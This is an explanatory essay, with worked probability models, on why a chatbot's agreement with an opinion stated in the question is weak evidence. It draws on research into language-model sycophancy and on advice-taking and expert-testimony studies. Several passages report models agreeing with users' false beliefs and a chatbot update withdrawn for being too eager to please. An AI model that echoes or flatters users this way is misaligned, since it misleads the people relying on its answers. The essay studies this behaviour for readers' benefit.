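# Mistaking an AI's echo of one's own view for independent corroboration

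## What does it mean to mistake an AI's echo for a second opinion?

People often ask AI chatbots to check something they already believe. Many include their own answer in the question, the chatbot agrees, and they become more confident. The agreement feels like a second opinion, even though a chatbot that has read the user's answer can repeat it without reaching it independently. Evidence about this mistake comes partly from tests of AI models and partly from older psychological research on how people take advice.

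A tenant has moved out of a flat and is waiting for her deposit. She is about 70 percent sure that local law gives the landlord 30 days to return it. She asks a chatbot, "I think the landlord has 30 days to return my deposit, am I right?" The chatbot says yes and adds a sentence or two on why the law allows landlords that long. She is now 90 percent sure and stops looking.

Suppose she had instead asked a colleague who once rented in the same town how long landlords have, without mentioning her own guess, and the colleague had said 30 days. That answer would match the chatbot's. But nothing in her question pointed to 30, so the colleague could just as easily have said 14 or 60, and she would have had a fair chance of discovering a wrong belief. Her question to the chatbot included her guess. Whether it would have corrected her depends on how it treats opinions in users' questions, and she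 can't tell that from its reply.

### Why the user's opinion is part of the input

A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To write an answer, the program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In one of the textbook's examples, the text is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely next word, and after "Charles" is added, "Darwin" is likely to follow.

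All of the text bears on each new word. It includes the system prompt, a set of instructions that goes in ahead of the user's message without the user seeing it, and it includes the words that the model has itself just produced. So when the tenant asks how long a landlord has, the answer must contain a number, and the number has to come from whatever the model learned about tenancy law. When she asks whether 30 days is right, "yes" is a natural way to begin, and her own belief is one of the things that make it likely. After "yes", the explanation continues a text that already contains the verdict. It may be a perfectly good explanation, but she should not assume that it came first. (Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. That reasoning, too, starts from a prompt with her opinion in it.)

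A model could still take in a user's opinion and set it aside, as a careful doctor does with a patient's self-diagnosis. How far it sets the opinion aside depends on its training.

Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, the model writes responses, the developers' system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. Some of the scores come from human ratings, often through a second model that has learned to predict which of two responses people will prefer. If the raters like agreement, responses that agree with the user get higher scores.

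Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that human raters had compared, and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response the raters chose. The raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature shifted the probability of winning by more than about 6 percent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training can amplify a small bias. The model that predicts ratings can learn the rule that agreement is good, which further training then reinforces. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and began withdrawing it within days because the chatbot had become too eager to please. OpenAI thought the clicks had probably contributed.

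Two papers from late 2026 suggest that human ratings contribute less to AI models' tendency to agree with users than most researchers had assumed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. Most of the tendency was present before the models were trained on any preference data, and the preference stage increased it in only 4 of 9 comparisons. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human ratings and found only a weak preference for validating responses, often strongest where the user deserved agreement. Ratings can reward agreement, but the tendency seems to have other causes too, and it makes no difference to the tenant which of them produced her "yes".

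### Sycophancy and echo

Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy, but they differ in what they count as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that checked whether models agreed with false statements, endorsed what a user did in a personal conflict, supported the user's politics, or failed to question how the user had framed a problem.

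An echo is agreement that comes from the advisor knowing the user's opinion, not from the advisor's own judgment. It is narrower than sycophancy. Sycophancy describes how a model behaves over many conversations, while an echo is a single event defined by its cause. The two often occur together, but not always. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told they did nothing wrong. The reply is sycophantic because it flatters the user, but it isn't an echo because it contradicts what the user said they believed.

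An answer can also be an echo without being sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only where the situation called for correction or resistance, so a "yes" to a true claim doesn't count. That seems right as a standard for how a model should behave, since a chatbot shouldn't dispute correct statements. But the same "yes" may still be an echo if the model would have agreed just as readily with a false claim, and a grader can't tell whether it would have from one correct reply.

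### What independence requires

The tenant wanted independent corroboration, meaning agreement from a source whose errors have no connection with her own. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, point out that the opinions of two competent people are almost never independent in the simplest statistical sense. If one juror thinks the defendant is guilty, it is more likely that the defendant is guilty, and therefore more likely that another competent juror thinks so too. Their opinions are correlated because both respond to the facts.

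The more useful condition is independence given the truth. Write *x* for the true state of affairs and *o*₁ and *o*₂ for the two opinions. The condition is then

$$\Pr(o_2 \mid o_1, x) = \Pr(o_2 \mid x)$$

Two opinions are independent in this sense if hearing one wouldn't help someone who already knows the truth guess the other. Suppose the legal limit is 21 days, and a lawyer who knows this learns that the tenant believes it is 30. The lawyer has no new reason to expect the colleague to say 30, but does have a new reason to expect that answer from a chatbot that tends to repeat what users tell it.

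Dietrich and Spiekermann trace such connections with causal diagrams, which help to sort the ways the tenant and an advisor might come to agree on 30 days.

- **Both found the truth separately.** The tenant read the statute, and the colleague once had to fight for a deposit. The only thing that links their answers is the law itself.
- **Both share a source or a bias.** In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, sunny weather puts every juror in a forgiving mood, so they lean toward acquittal together without having spoken. The tenant and the colleague might likewise have read the same out-of-date web page.
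- **One copied the other.** Here one opinion causes the other, which Dietrich and Spiekermann's conditions for independence exclude from the outset. If most people blindly follow an opinion leader, they note, the majority is no wiser than the leader.

Only copying makes an echo. The tenant who gets one is an opinion leader with a following of one.

A shared source is a different problem, and it can affect an AI's answer even when the user doesn't reveal their opinion. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, some of which their users have also read. Withholding one's opinion removes the echo, but if the out-of-date page was in the training data, the chatbot may still answer "30 days" to a neutral question.

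One way to recognise an echo is to ask what the advisor would have told somebody with the opposite view. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest asking a chatbot "Are movies getting longer, or is it just me?" and then the same question with "shorter". The user is likely to get an affirming reply both times. An advisor who had read the old web page would say 30 days whatever the tenant believed, whereas an echo would have said 14 if the tenant had written 14. A reply can also have both causes, as when what the model has learned about the law leaves two answers almost equally likely and the tenant's opinion decides between them.

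An echo can also be correct. If the limit really is 30 days, the tenant loses nothing by relying on the chatbot's answer. But she still had no reason to raise her confidence from 70 percent to 90.

### How psychologists measure the use of advice

In the standard experiment on advice, called the judge-advisor system, one person (the judge) estimates some quantity, sees another person's (the advisor's) estimate, and then gives a final estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, had 27 students do this 60 times each, estimating air distances between European Union capitals. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7 after both the first and the final estimate.

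The experiment yields two measures. One is the weight of advice, the share of the gap between judge and advisor that the judge closes:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first estimates a distance at 1,000 kilometres, hears an advisor say 1,400 and settles on 1,120 has moved 30 percent of the way to the advisor's figure, giving the advice a weight of 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, splitting the difference gives 0.5 and adopting the advice outright gives 1. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets from 17,296 people, found that people on average stayed closer to their own view than to the advisor's. They moved 32 percent of the way when the advisor seemed poor, 37 percent when the advisor was described neutrally and 48 percent when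 the advisor seemed good.

The other measure is the change in confidence, which is the final rating minus the first. It matters more for studying echoes because when the advisor repeats the judge's estimate, the denominator of the weight of advice is zero and the weight is undefined. The judge can't move toward an estimate they already hold, so any effect of the echo has to appear as a change in confidence.

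Schultze and colleagues found something similar. When the advice was closest to their own estimate, students kept that estimate about 80 percent of the time, but their confidence rose. They believed the advice came from a capable participant in an earlier study. A computer had produced it by raising or lowering each student's first estimate by a percentage, so the students were drawing reassurance from a slightly altered version of their own guess.

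The students could not have known that, and it would be harsh to call them careless. The judge-advisor system ordinarily requires the advisor's estimate to be "provided independently", in the words of *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, and the students had every reason to think it was. The tenant is in a different position because she typed the 30 herself.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

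Anyone who thinks the tenant has made a mistake must accept two claims. The first, about the chatbot, is that its echo carries little information. That depends on how much more likely the chatbot was to agree with her if she was right than if she was wrong. Researchers can test this without human participants by giving a model true and false opinions and counting how often it agrees with each. These rates differ a good deal between models.

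The other claim is that people treat an echo as if it were strong evidence. Tests of a model alone can't establish this; researchers have to measure people's confidence before and after the model agrees with them. The claim could be false even if every chatbot constantly flattered its users, because users might know this and discount the agreement. A rise in confidence doesn't prove the claim by itself either. If a model agrees more readily with true opinions than with false ones, its agreement gives users some reason to be more confident, and only the increase beyond what that reason justifies is an error.

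Experiments with AI give mixed results on this second matter. Batista and Griffiths had people try to work out a hidden number rule with a chatbot, and those who used an ordinary, unmodified model grew more confident although very few of them found the rule. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with chatbots that ranged from blunt to fawning, and found no significant difference in how often they changed their opinions. But people who talked with the blunt version were more likely to lose confidence than people who talked with the ordinary one. An agreeable chatbot may therefore do some of its harm by failing to raise doubts that a franker advisor would have raised, and a study that only compared its users before and after the conversation would miss that harm.

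## How much should an advisor's agreement raise your confidence?

One "yes" raised the tenant's confidence from 70 percent to 90 percent. Whether that increase was too large depends on how strong the "yes" was as evidence, which we can calculate with probability theory.

### Treating an opinion as data

*Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) surveys research on how people should use experts whose reasoning they can't check. One approach goes back to Morris, who argued in 1974 that consulting an expert is like performing an experiment. The result is unknown beforehand, and what to conclude from it depends on how likely it was under each possible state of the world. In a thought experiment Valsecchi describes for judging this, an honest clairvoyant reveals the truth to you, and you ask yourself what you would then expect the expert to say. If you would expect the same answer whatever the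 clairvoyant revealed, the expert's opinion is no use to you.

For a yes-or-no question the arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. At 70 percent the tenant's odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{agrees})}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agrees})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{agrees} \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(\text{agrees} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

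The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of agreement, which is the probability that the advisor agrees if the user is right, divided by the probability that the advisor agrees if the user is wrong. Anything else about the advisor, such as a fluent explanation or a good reputation, should raise the tenant's confidence only if it goes along with a higher ratio.

An advisor who agrees with 80 percent of true opinions and 20 percent of false ones has a ratio of 4. One who agrees with 98 percent of true opinions and 92 percent of false ones has a ratio of only 1.07, even though this advisor agrees more often with people who are right. For the tenant's confidence to rise from 70 percent to 90, she needed a ratio of about 3.9. She therefore gave the chatbot's "yes" almost the same weight she should have given the answer of a colleague who gets such questions right four times in five and didn't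 know what she thought.

Researchers with an answer key can classify each agreement, as *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) does, as genuine if the user was right or sycophantic if the user was wrong. The tenant asked because she doesn't know the answer, so she has to rely on how often each kind occurs.

### An advisor that sometimes echoes

Suppose an advisor repeats the user's opinion with probability *s*, the echo rate, whatever the truth is. Otherwise it answers independently and is right with probability *a*.

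If the user is right, the advisor can agree in two ways. It can echo, with probability *s*, or it can work out the right answer for itself, with probability (1 − *s*)*a*. If the user is wrong, it can again agree by echoing, or it can independently make the same mistake, with probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*). Dividing one total by the other gives

$$\text{likelihood ratio of agreement} = \frac{s + (1-s)a}{s + (1-s)(1-a)}$$

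The table applies this to a user who starts at 70 percent and an advisor with an accuracy of 0.8.

| Echo rate | Chance of "yes" if user is right | Chance of "yes" if user is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Justified confidence after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 71% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |

If the tenant's chatbot echoes her view half the time, 12 of the 20 points she gained are a confidence premium, meaning a rise in confidence beyond what the evidence warrants. If it echoes her 90% of the time, 19 of the 20 are.

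Even a little echoing makes agreement much weaker evidence. An echo rate of 0.1 lowers the ratio from 4 to 2.9, because the advisor agrees with true opinions only slightly more often (82 percent of the time instead of 80) but with false ones much more often (28 percent instead of 20).

Greater accuracy can't make up for an advisor's echoing. If its independent answers are always right, the ratio becomes 1/*s*. A chatbot that echoes half the time but is otherwise always right therefore has a ratio of 2, which would justify 82 percent confidence. At an echo rate of 0.9, its agreement would justify only 72 percent. Better models may know far more tenancy law than their predecessors, but their agreement won't be worth much more unless they also echo less.

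The tenant doesn't know the echo rate. For a single answer, she can use her best guess at its average, because the fraction's numerator and denominator are both linear in *s*. If she thinks the chatbot is equally likely to always echo her or never echo her, she should treat it as echoing half the time and raise her confidence only to 78 percent.

Tests of real models give some idea of what echo rate to assume. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models factual questions along with a user's suggestion that conflicted with the model's own answer. Half the suggestions were correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent. In the echo model that share is the echo rate, since an echo changes the reply only when the advisor would otherwise have disagreed. With an accuracy of 0.8 for both, a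 "yes" from Opus 5 would raise the tenant's confidence to 84 percent and a "yes" from Sonnet 5 would raise it to 73 percent. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates for everyday use, because the models had first got half the questions wrong, a much larger share than most users would meet.

The number of possible answers also matters, and the tenant's question has more than two. Suppose there are five plausible time limits, and the colleague who hasn't heard her guess is right 80 percent of the time and spreads mistakes evenly over the other four. If the tenant is wrong, the colleague will say 30 days by chance only 5 percent of the time. The ratio rises to 16, and an unprompted "30" would justify 97 percent confidence. For a chatbot that has seen her guess and echoes it half the time, the extra options raise the ratio only from 1.5 to 1.7, and justified confidence from 78 percent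 to 80. When two people separately arrive at the same unusual answer, their agreement is strong evidence, but it loses most of that strength if one of them named the answer in the question.

### Why disagreement keeps its value

Now suppose the chatbot had said no. In the echo model it can do so only when it is answering independently. The chance of a "no" is (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*) if the user is right and (1 − *s*)*a* if the user is wrong. The factor (1 − *s*) cancels:

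$$\text{likelihood ratio of disagreement} = \frac{(1-s)(1-a)}{(1-s)a} = \frac{1-a}{a}$$

With an accuracy of 0.8, the ratio is 0.25, and the tenant's confidence should fall from 70 percent to about 37 percent. The drop is the same whether the chatbot never echoes or echoes 99 times in 100. (If it always echoes, it never says "no".) Echoing only produces agreement, so a "no" has to be a judgment and deserves the same weight as a "no" from the colleague.

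Echoing does change how often the tenant will hear a "no." If she is 70 percent sure, she should expect one 38 percent of the time from an advisor that never echoes and about 4 percent of the time from one that echoes at a rate of 0.9. The blog post *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, on Overcoming Bias, states the general principle that, before receiving information, you should expect it to change your estimate by zero on average. If you know that watching car advertisements tends to make you like the car more, you are reacting wrongly to them. At an echo rate of 0.9, the tenant's confidence has a 96 percent chance of rising just over one point and a 4 percent chance of falling 33 points, so the expected change is zero.

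Her actual reaction fails this test. If her confidence rises to 90 percent after every "yes" and falls to 37 percent after every "no", it will average 88 percent after she asks this chatbot. She could have predicted that increase before typing the question, so asking doesn't really check her belief.

The cancellation holds only if the advisor never contradicts the user for reasons unconnected with the truth and echoes true and false opinions at the same rate. Small failures of the first condition matter a great deal when the advisor nearly always agrees, because random contradictions can then make up a large share of its few disagreements. Suppose a chatbot echoes 90 percent of the time, contradicts the user at random 2 percent of the time, perhaps because it misread the question, and answers independently the remaining 8 percent. A "no" from this chatbot should lower the tenant's confidence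 to 50 percent, not 37. If the chatbot never echoed, the same 2 percent of random contradictions would leave her at 39 percent.

Political scientists reached a related conclusion about human advisors. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applies Calvert's 1985 model to foreign policy decisions. Myers argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased advisor can alert a leader to dangers in a proposal in a way that a neutral advisor's can't. The echo model doesn't support a claim this strong, because in that model a "no" from a biased advisor is exactly as good as one from a neutral advisor. For it to be better, the advisor would have to be more likely to overcome its bias when the user is wrong than when the user is right.

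### When the echo rate depends on the truth

Let the advisor echo true opinions at a rate *s*<sub>T</sub> and false ones at a rate *s*<sub>F</sub>. The two ratios become

$$\text{agreement: } \frac{s_T + (1-s_T)a}{s_F + (1-s_F)(1-a)} \qquad \text{disagreement: } \frac{(1-s_T)(1-a)}{(1-s_F)\,a}$$

An advisor with an accuracy of 0.8 might echo 90 percent of true opinions but only 50 percent of false ones. Its "yes" has a ratio of 1.6 and justifies 79 percent confidence, compared with 71 percent if it echoed true and false opinions alike at 90 percent. Its "yes" is stronger evidence because echoing false opinions less often is itself a kind of judgment. Its "no" has a ratio of 0.05 and should lower the tenant's confidence to 10 percent, which is Calvert's result. If the two echo rates were reversed, a "yes" would be very weak evidence against her opinion and should lower her confidence to 69.5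 percent.

There is some reason to expect models to echo true opinions more often than false ones. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave in to the user more often when their original answer was wrong than when it was right. On a yes-or-no question, if the model is wrong and the user disagrees with it, the user must be right, so a model that gives in is adopting the correct answer. The advantage is smaller on open questions, where the model and the user can be wrong in different ways and the model may swap its own mistake for the user's. Models in the study also abandoned a fair number of correct answers.

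*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed to calculate both ratios. The researchers asked three models, Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, 12,165 yes-or-no questions taken from Chinese web searches. They asked each question with no opinion, with "I think the answer is Yes" and with "I think the answer is No". The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and were tested with and without written reasoning. Because every question was asked with both opinions, the results include how often each model agreed with users who were right and with users who were wrong. For example, Qwen with reasoning agreed with 71.0 percent of correct opinions and 41.4 percent of incorrect ones, a ratio of 1.7.

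| Model | Matching answer, no opinion given | Agreement, opinion given | Opposite answer, no opinion given | Disagreement, opinion given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Doubao | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Doubao, reasoning | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

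These models were far from pure echoes. A user who was 70 percent confident, stated an opinion and heard "yes" could justifiably have risen to between 80 and 85 percent. If the user had kept quiet and the model had given the same answer, the range would have been 83 to 89 percent. Much of what keeps the ratios low is ordinary error, since the models gave many wrong answers even when nobody had offered an opinion. It may well be too harsh, then, for the tenant to assume that her chatbot's "yes" means nothing.

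Disagreement behaved roughly as the echo model predicts. The ratio for disagreement stayed close to the neutral figure in four of the six settings. In the other two, DeepSeek and Doubao without reasoning, the models contradicted correct users somewhat more often than they answered the neutral question incorrectly. An answer of "uncertain" was weak evidence either way.

The two echo rates can be estimated from the same figures. Doubao with reasoning answered 62.8 percent of neutral questions correctly and agreed with 73.1 percent of correct opinions, so a correct opinion changed its answer in 28 percent of the cases where it would otherwise have been wrong. The echo rate for incorrect opinions was 13 percent. The rate was higher for correct opinions in four of the six settings, and in a fifth both rates were 8 percent. The echo model doesn't fit the sixth, DeepSeek without reasoning, because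 DeepSeek agreed with correct opinions less often than it answered neutral questions correctly.

These ratios are probably higher than a real user's would be, because Liu and colleagues assigned false opinions mechanically, pairing every question with the wrong answer. Real people's false opinions often come from sources that the model has also learned from, which raises its agreement with them and lowers the ratio even if the model never echoes the user.

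### Counting the same evidence twice

The echo model also shows a mistake that can raise people's confidence well above 90 percent. Suppose the tenant started with even odds that the limit was 30 days, then read a web page that raised her confidence to 70 percent. The page had a likelihood ratio of 7/3.

She now tells a chatbot what she believes, and the chatbot echoes it. If she treats the reply as a second opinion as good as her own, she multiplies by 7/3 again. Her odds rise to 5.4 and her confidence to 84 percent. If she gets three echoes and counts each as a fresh opinion, she multiplies by 7/3 three times:

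$$\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^4 \approx 29.6, \qquad \frac{29.6}{30.6} \approx 97\%$$

All the evidence she has is still the one web page, and 70 percent is still the right figure. This is double-counting: updating a second time on evidence one has already used, because it has come back through another source. French, whom Valsecchi cites, raised the problem in the 1980s in the form of an expert who is "the ultimate yes-man", and whose client might change their mind on hearing their own opinion replayed. Every multiplication the tenant does is correct. Her mistake comes earlier, in assuming that each reply had a ratio of 7/3 when it had a ratio of 1, and being careful with the sums won't help her find it. (A long conversation adds the further difficulty that each reply may also change her view of how much the chatbot echoes.)

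Someone who suspects one chatbot of echoing might put the same question to several. How much this helps depends on whether they echo separately or together. If each of three chatbots has its own 50 percent chance of echoing and an accuracy of 0.8, three agreements have a combined ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 3.4, and justify 89 percent. But suppose that the wording of the question decides the matter, so that half of all wordings make every chatbot echo and the other half leave all of them free to answer independently. The ratio for three agreements is then

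$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8^3}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2^3} = 1.5$$

which is no better than one agreement. Ten agreements are worse than one. Their ratio is 1.1, enough to justify 72 percent. Ten independent advisors who are each right 80 percent of the time would all back a correct opinion only about one time in nine, so when all ten do back it, the likeliest explanation is that the question led them to.

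Shared mistakes also make agreement weaker evidence, even when no one has revealed an opinion. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that the majority of a group of independent, better-than-chance voters becomes more reliable as the group grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation of panels whose members are each right 70 percent of the time. If 14 advisors make their mistakes independently, all of them will be wrong about 5 times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden variables that determine whether each advisor is right, this happens about 5 times in 10,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, about 150 times in 10,000.

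### Estimates with correlated errors

When the answer to a question is a number, advice can improve it without confirming or contradicting it. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, set out the standard rule for combining the two estimates. If the judge and the advisor are independent and equally accurate, the judge should average their estimates equally. If one is more accurate, that estimate should get more weight. For instance, when the judge's error variance (the average squared error of an unbiased estimate) is three times the advisor's, the advice should get a weight of 75 percent.

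The benefit of averaging comes from errors that point in different directions and partly cancel. Let each estimate have error variance σ², and let ρ be the error correlation, the degree to which the two go wrong in the same direction on the same questions. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 + 2\rho\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

With ρ = 0, averaging halves the variance and reduces the typical error by about 29 percent. With ρ = 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.9σ² and the typical error by about 5 percent. With ρ = 1, as in a complete echo, the second estimate has exactly the same errors as the first, so averaging doesn't reduce them.

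Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed the loss as a number of opinions. A set of *n* equally good sources, each pair with error correlation ρ, is worth as much as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Two opinions count as 2 when ρ is 0, as 1.11 when it is 0.8 and as 1 when it is 1. At a correlation of 0.8, ten opinions count as only 1.22, and no number of them can ever count as more than 1.25. Clemen and Winkler called such limits "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) has the same two extremes for experts who state probabilities. A large number of exact copies is no more accurate than one expert, while many independent experts together come close to perfect information.

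A correlation of 0.8 is plausible even among people. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected figures from earlier studies: 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were correlated to that degree, the thirteen were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Two experts' estimates may also move together simply because both follow the truth, whereas Clemen and Winkler's formula concerns only their errors. But Broomell and Budescu point to causes that would produce shared errors too, such as similar training and the same data.

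An advisor's independence can matter more than their skill. If an equally skilled advisor's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with yours, averaging your estimates reduces the variance from σ² to 0.9σ². An independent advisor with twice your error variance reduces it to 0.75σ² with simple averaging, or 0.67σ² with the best weights. The tenant might therefore learn more from a colleague with a mediocre memory than from a knowledgeable chatbot that has read her guess.

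### Partial echoes

An advisor's estimate can also move partway toward the user's. In the air-distance task, a user might tell the chatbot that they guess 1,000 kilometres. The chatbot would have said 1,400 on its own, but the guess pulls it halfway, so it says 1,200. If the two original estimates are independent and equally good, 1,200 is already the best combined estimate, and the user should adopt it. A user who thinks 1,200 is an independent estimate will instead average it with the original guess and settle on 1,100. That answer gives the user's guess a weight of three quarters and has a variance of 0.625σ², compared with 0.5σ² for the best estimate. The advice distance, which is the gap between the advisor's estimate and the user's first one, has also shrunk from 400 kilometres to 200, so the user's guess seems more accurate.

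Words can shift in the same way. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far the confidence that a model expresses follows the confidence that the user expresses. They wrote 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, some sounding convinced and others sceptical, and had other AI models judge the probability that each prompt and each reply conveyed. For each claim they then fitted the line

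$$\operatorname{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(v)$$

where *v* is the probability the user seems to assign to the claim, *c* is the probability the reply conveys, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The score is the average slope β multiplied by 100. At 0 the user's attitude makes no difference on average, and at 100 the reply moves as far as the user does.

In ordinary conversation, current flagship models scored from about 0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Suppose a model would sound undecided about a claim if the user did. If the user instead sounds 95 percent sure, a model with a slope of 0.28 will sound about 70 percent sure. Someone who took that answer as an independent opinion would count it as support for the claim, although the model's added confidence came entirely from how they had phrased the question.

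In principle, a user who knew the slope could correct for a partial echo by subtracting its effect to recover α, the model's own view. That is impossible with a chatbot that simply repeats the user. But nobody knows the slope for a particular claim, and it depends on how the user asks. When Botas and colleagues used prompts that set the model a task and took the claim for granted, every model's score rose. Claude Fable 5's score rose from about 0 to 19, and the highest flagship score was 70. With a slope of 0.7, the undecided model would sound 89 percent sure.

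## Can agreement still be evidence if the advisor heard your view first?

People often agree with a view after hearing it and thinking it over, and their agreement is presumably sometimes evidence that the view is right. Philosophers have debated when it is, mostly in the case of experts and their followers. The tenant's chatbot resembles a follower, so much of that debate applies to it.

### Followers who add nothing

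Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. He argues that the larger group does not always provide more evidence, and gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but anyone who has already heard the guru learns nothing from hearing the followers too.

Let *H* be a claim, *X*(*H*) the event that one person believes it and *Y*(*H*) the event that a second person does. The strength of their combined opinions as evidence is then a product of two fractions:

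$$\frac{\Pr(X(H)\,\&\,Y(H) \mid H)}{\Pr(X(H)\,\&\,Y(H) \mid \neg H)} = \frac{\Pr(X(H) \mid H)}{\Pr(X(H) \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{\Pr(Y(H) \mid X(H)\,\&\,H)}{\Pr(Y(H) \mid X(H)\,\&\,\neg H)}$$

The first fraction is the value of X's opinion alone, and the second is what Y adds. If X is the tenant and Y is her chatbot, the second fraction is the likelihood ratio of the chatbot's agreement. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in that fraction are 1, so the fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman points out that someone who goes along with X only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, also adds nothing if the rate is the same for true and false claims. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X.

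Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a user who sends the same question twice may get a "yes" and then a "no". But the fact that a chatbot can say "no" doesn't by itself make its "yes" evidence. Barnett illustrates this in *Belief Dependence*. Before answering a question in a logic exam, a student called Chad rolls a die. If it lands on six, he writes the opposite of his classmate Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies her. Nobody can be sure what he will write, and if Beth is good at logic he will usually be right. But someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns only whether Chad rolled a six when they see his.

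For Y's agreement to add evidence, Goldman requires only that Y be more likely to share X's belief when it is true than when it is false. This is weaker than requiring full independence given the truth. Goldman says Y can meet the condition by forming the belief without relying on X, as a second eyewitness does. Y can also meet it by listening to X's reasons, thinking of objections that X never considered, finding that they fail, and agreeing. An advisor who has heard the user's view can still do this. But Goldman wouldn't assume by default that two experts meet the condition, because people in the same field have often learned from the same third person.

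### Followers who choose well

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. According to Alves and Posselt in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, the assumption is that a claim is no more probable when a person and their follower both believe it than when that person alone does. Coady's counterexample is a group of people who repeat a weather forecaster's predictions. They may not be able to forecast well themselves but may be good at judging who can. If they follow this forecaster because of a good record, their agreement is a reason to trust the forecast. Coady calls this ability to recognise experts meta-expertise.

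For example, suppose rain and no rain are equally likely, and a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or bad (right half the time). If the forecaster predicts rain, a listener should be 70 percent confident of rain. The listener's neighbour knows nothing about weather but adopts good forecasters' predictions 80 percent of the time and bad forecasters' predictions 20 percent of the time. If the neighbour adopts this forecast, the listener's confidence should rise to 82 percent.

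But this neighbour adopts 59 percent of true forecasts and only 30 percent of false ones, because good forecasters are right more often. The neighbour therefore isn't a non-discriminating reflector in Goldman's sense, and Goldman's formula handles the case correctly. Coady is still right that a follower can add evidence without looking at the question.

Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on the work of a few colleagues, they would be well placed to judge which colleagues to rely on. But Alexandra doesn't accept Coady's similar argument that a rumour normally becomes more credible as it spreads, because people tend to pass on what they find plausible. Alexandra objects that people who share false beliefs will find the wrong rumours plausible, as anti-Semitic populations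 in medieval Europe did with the blood libel. Workplace rumours do tend to be accurate, but people at work need the truth, often have relevant information and know which colleagues are unreliable.

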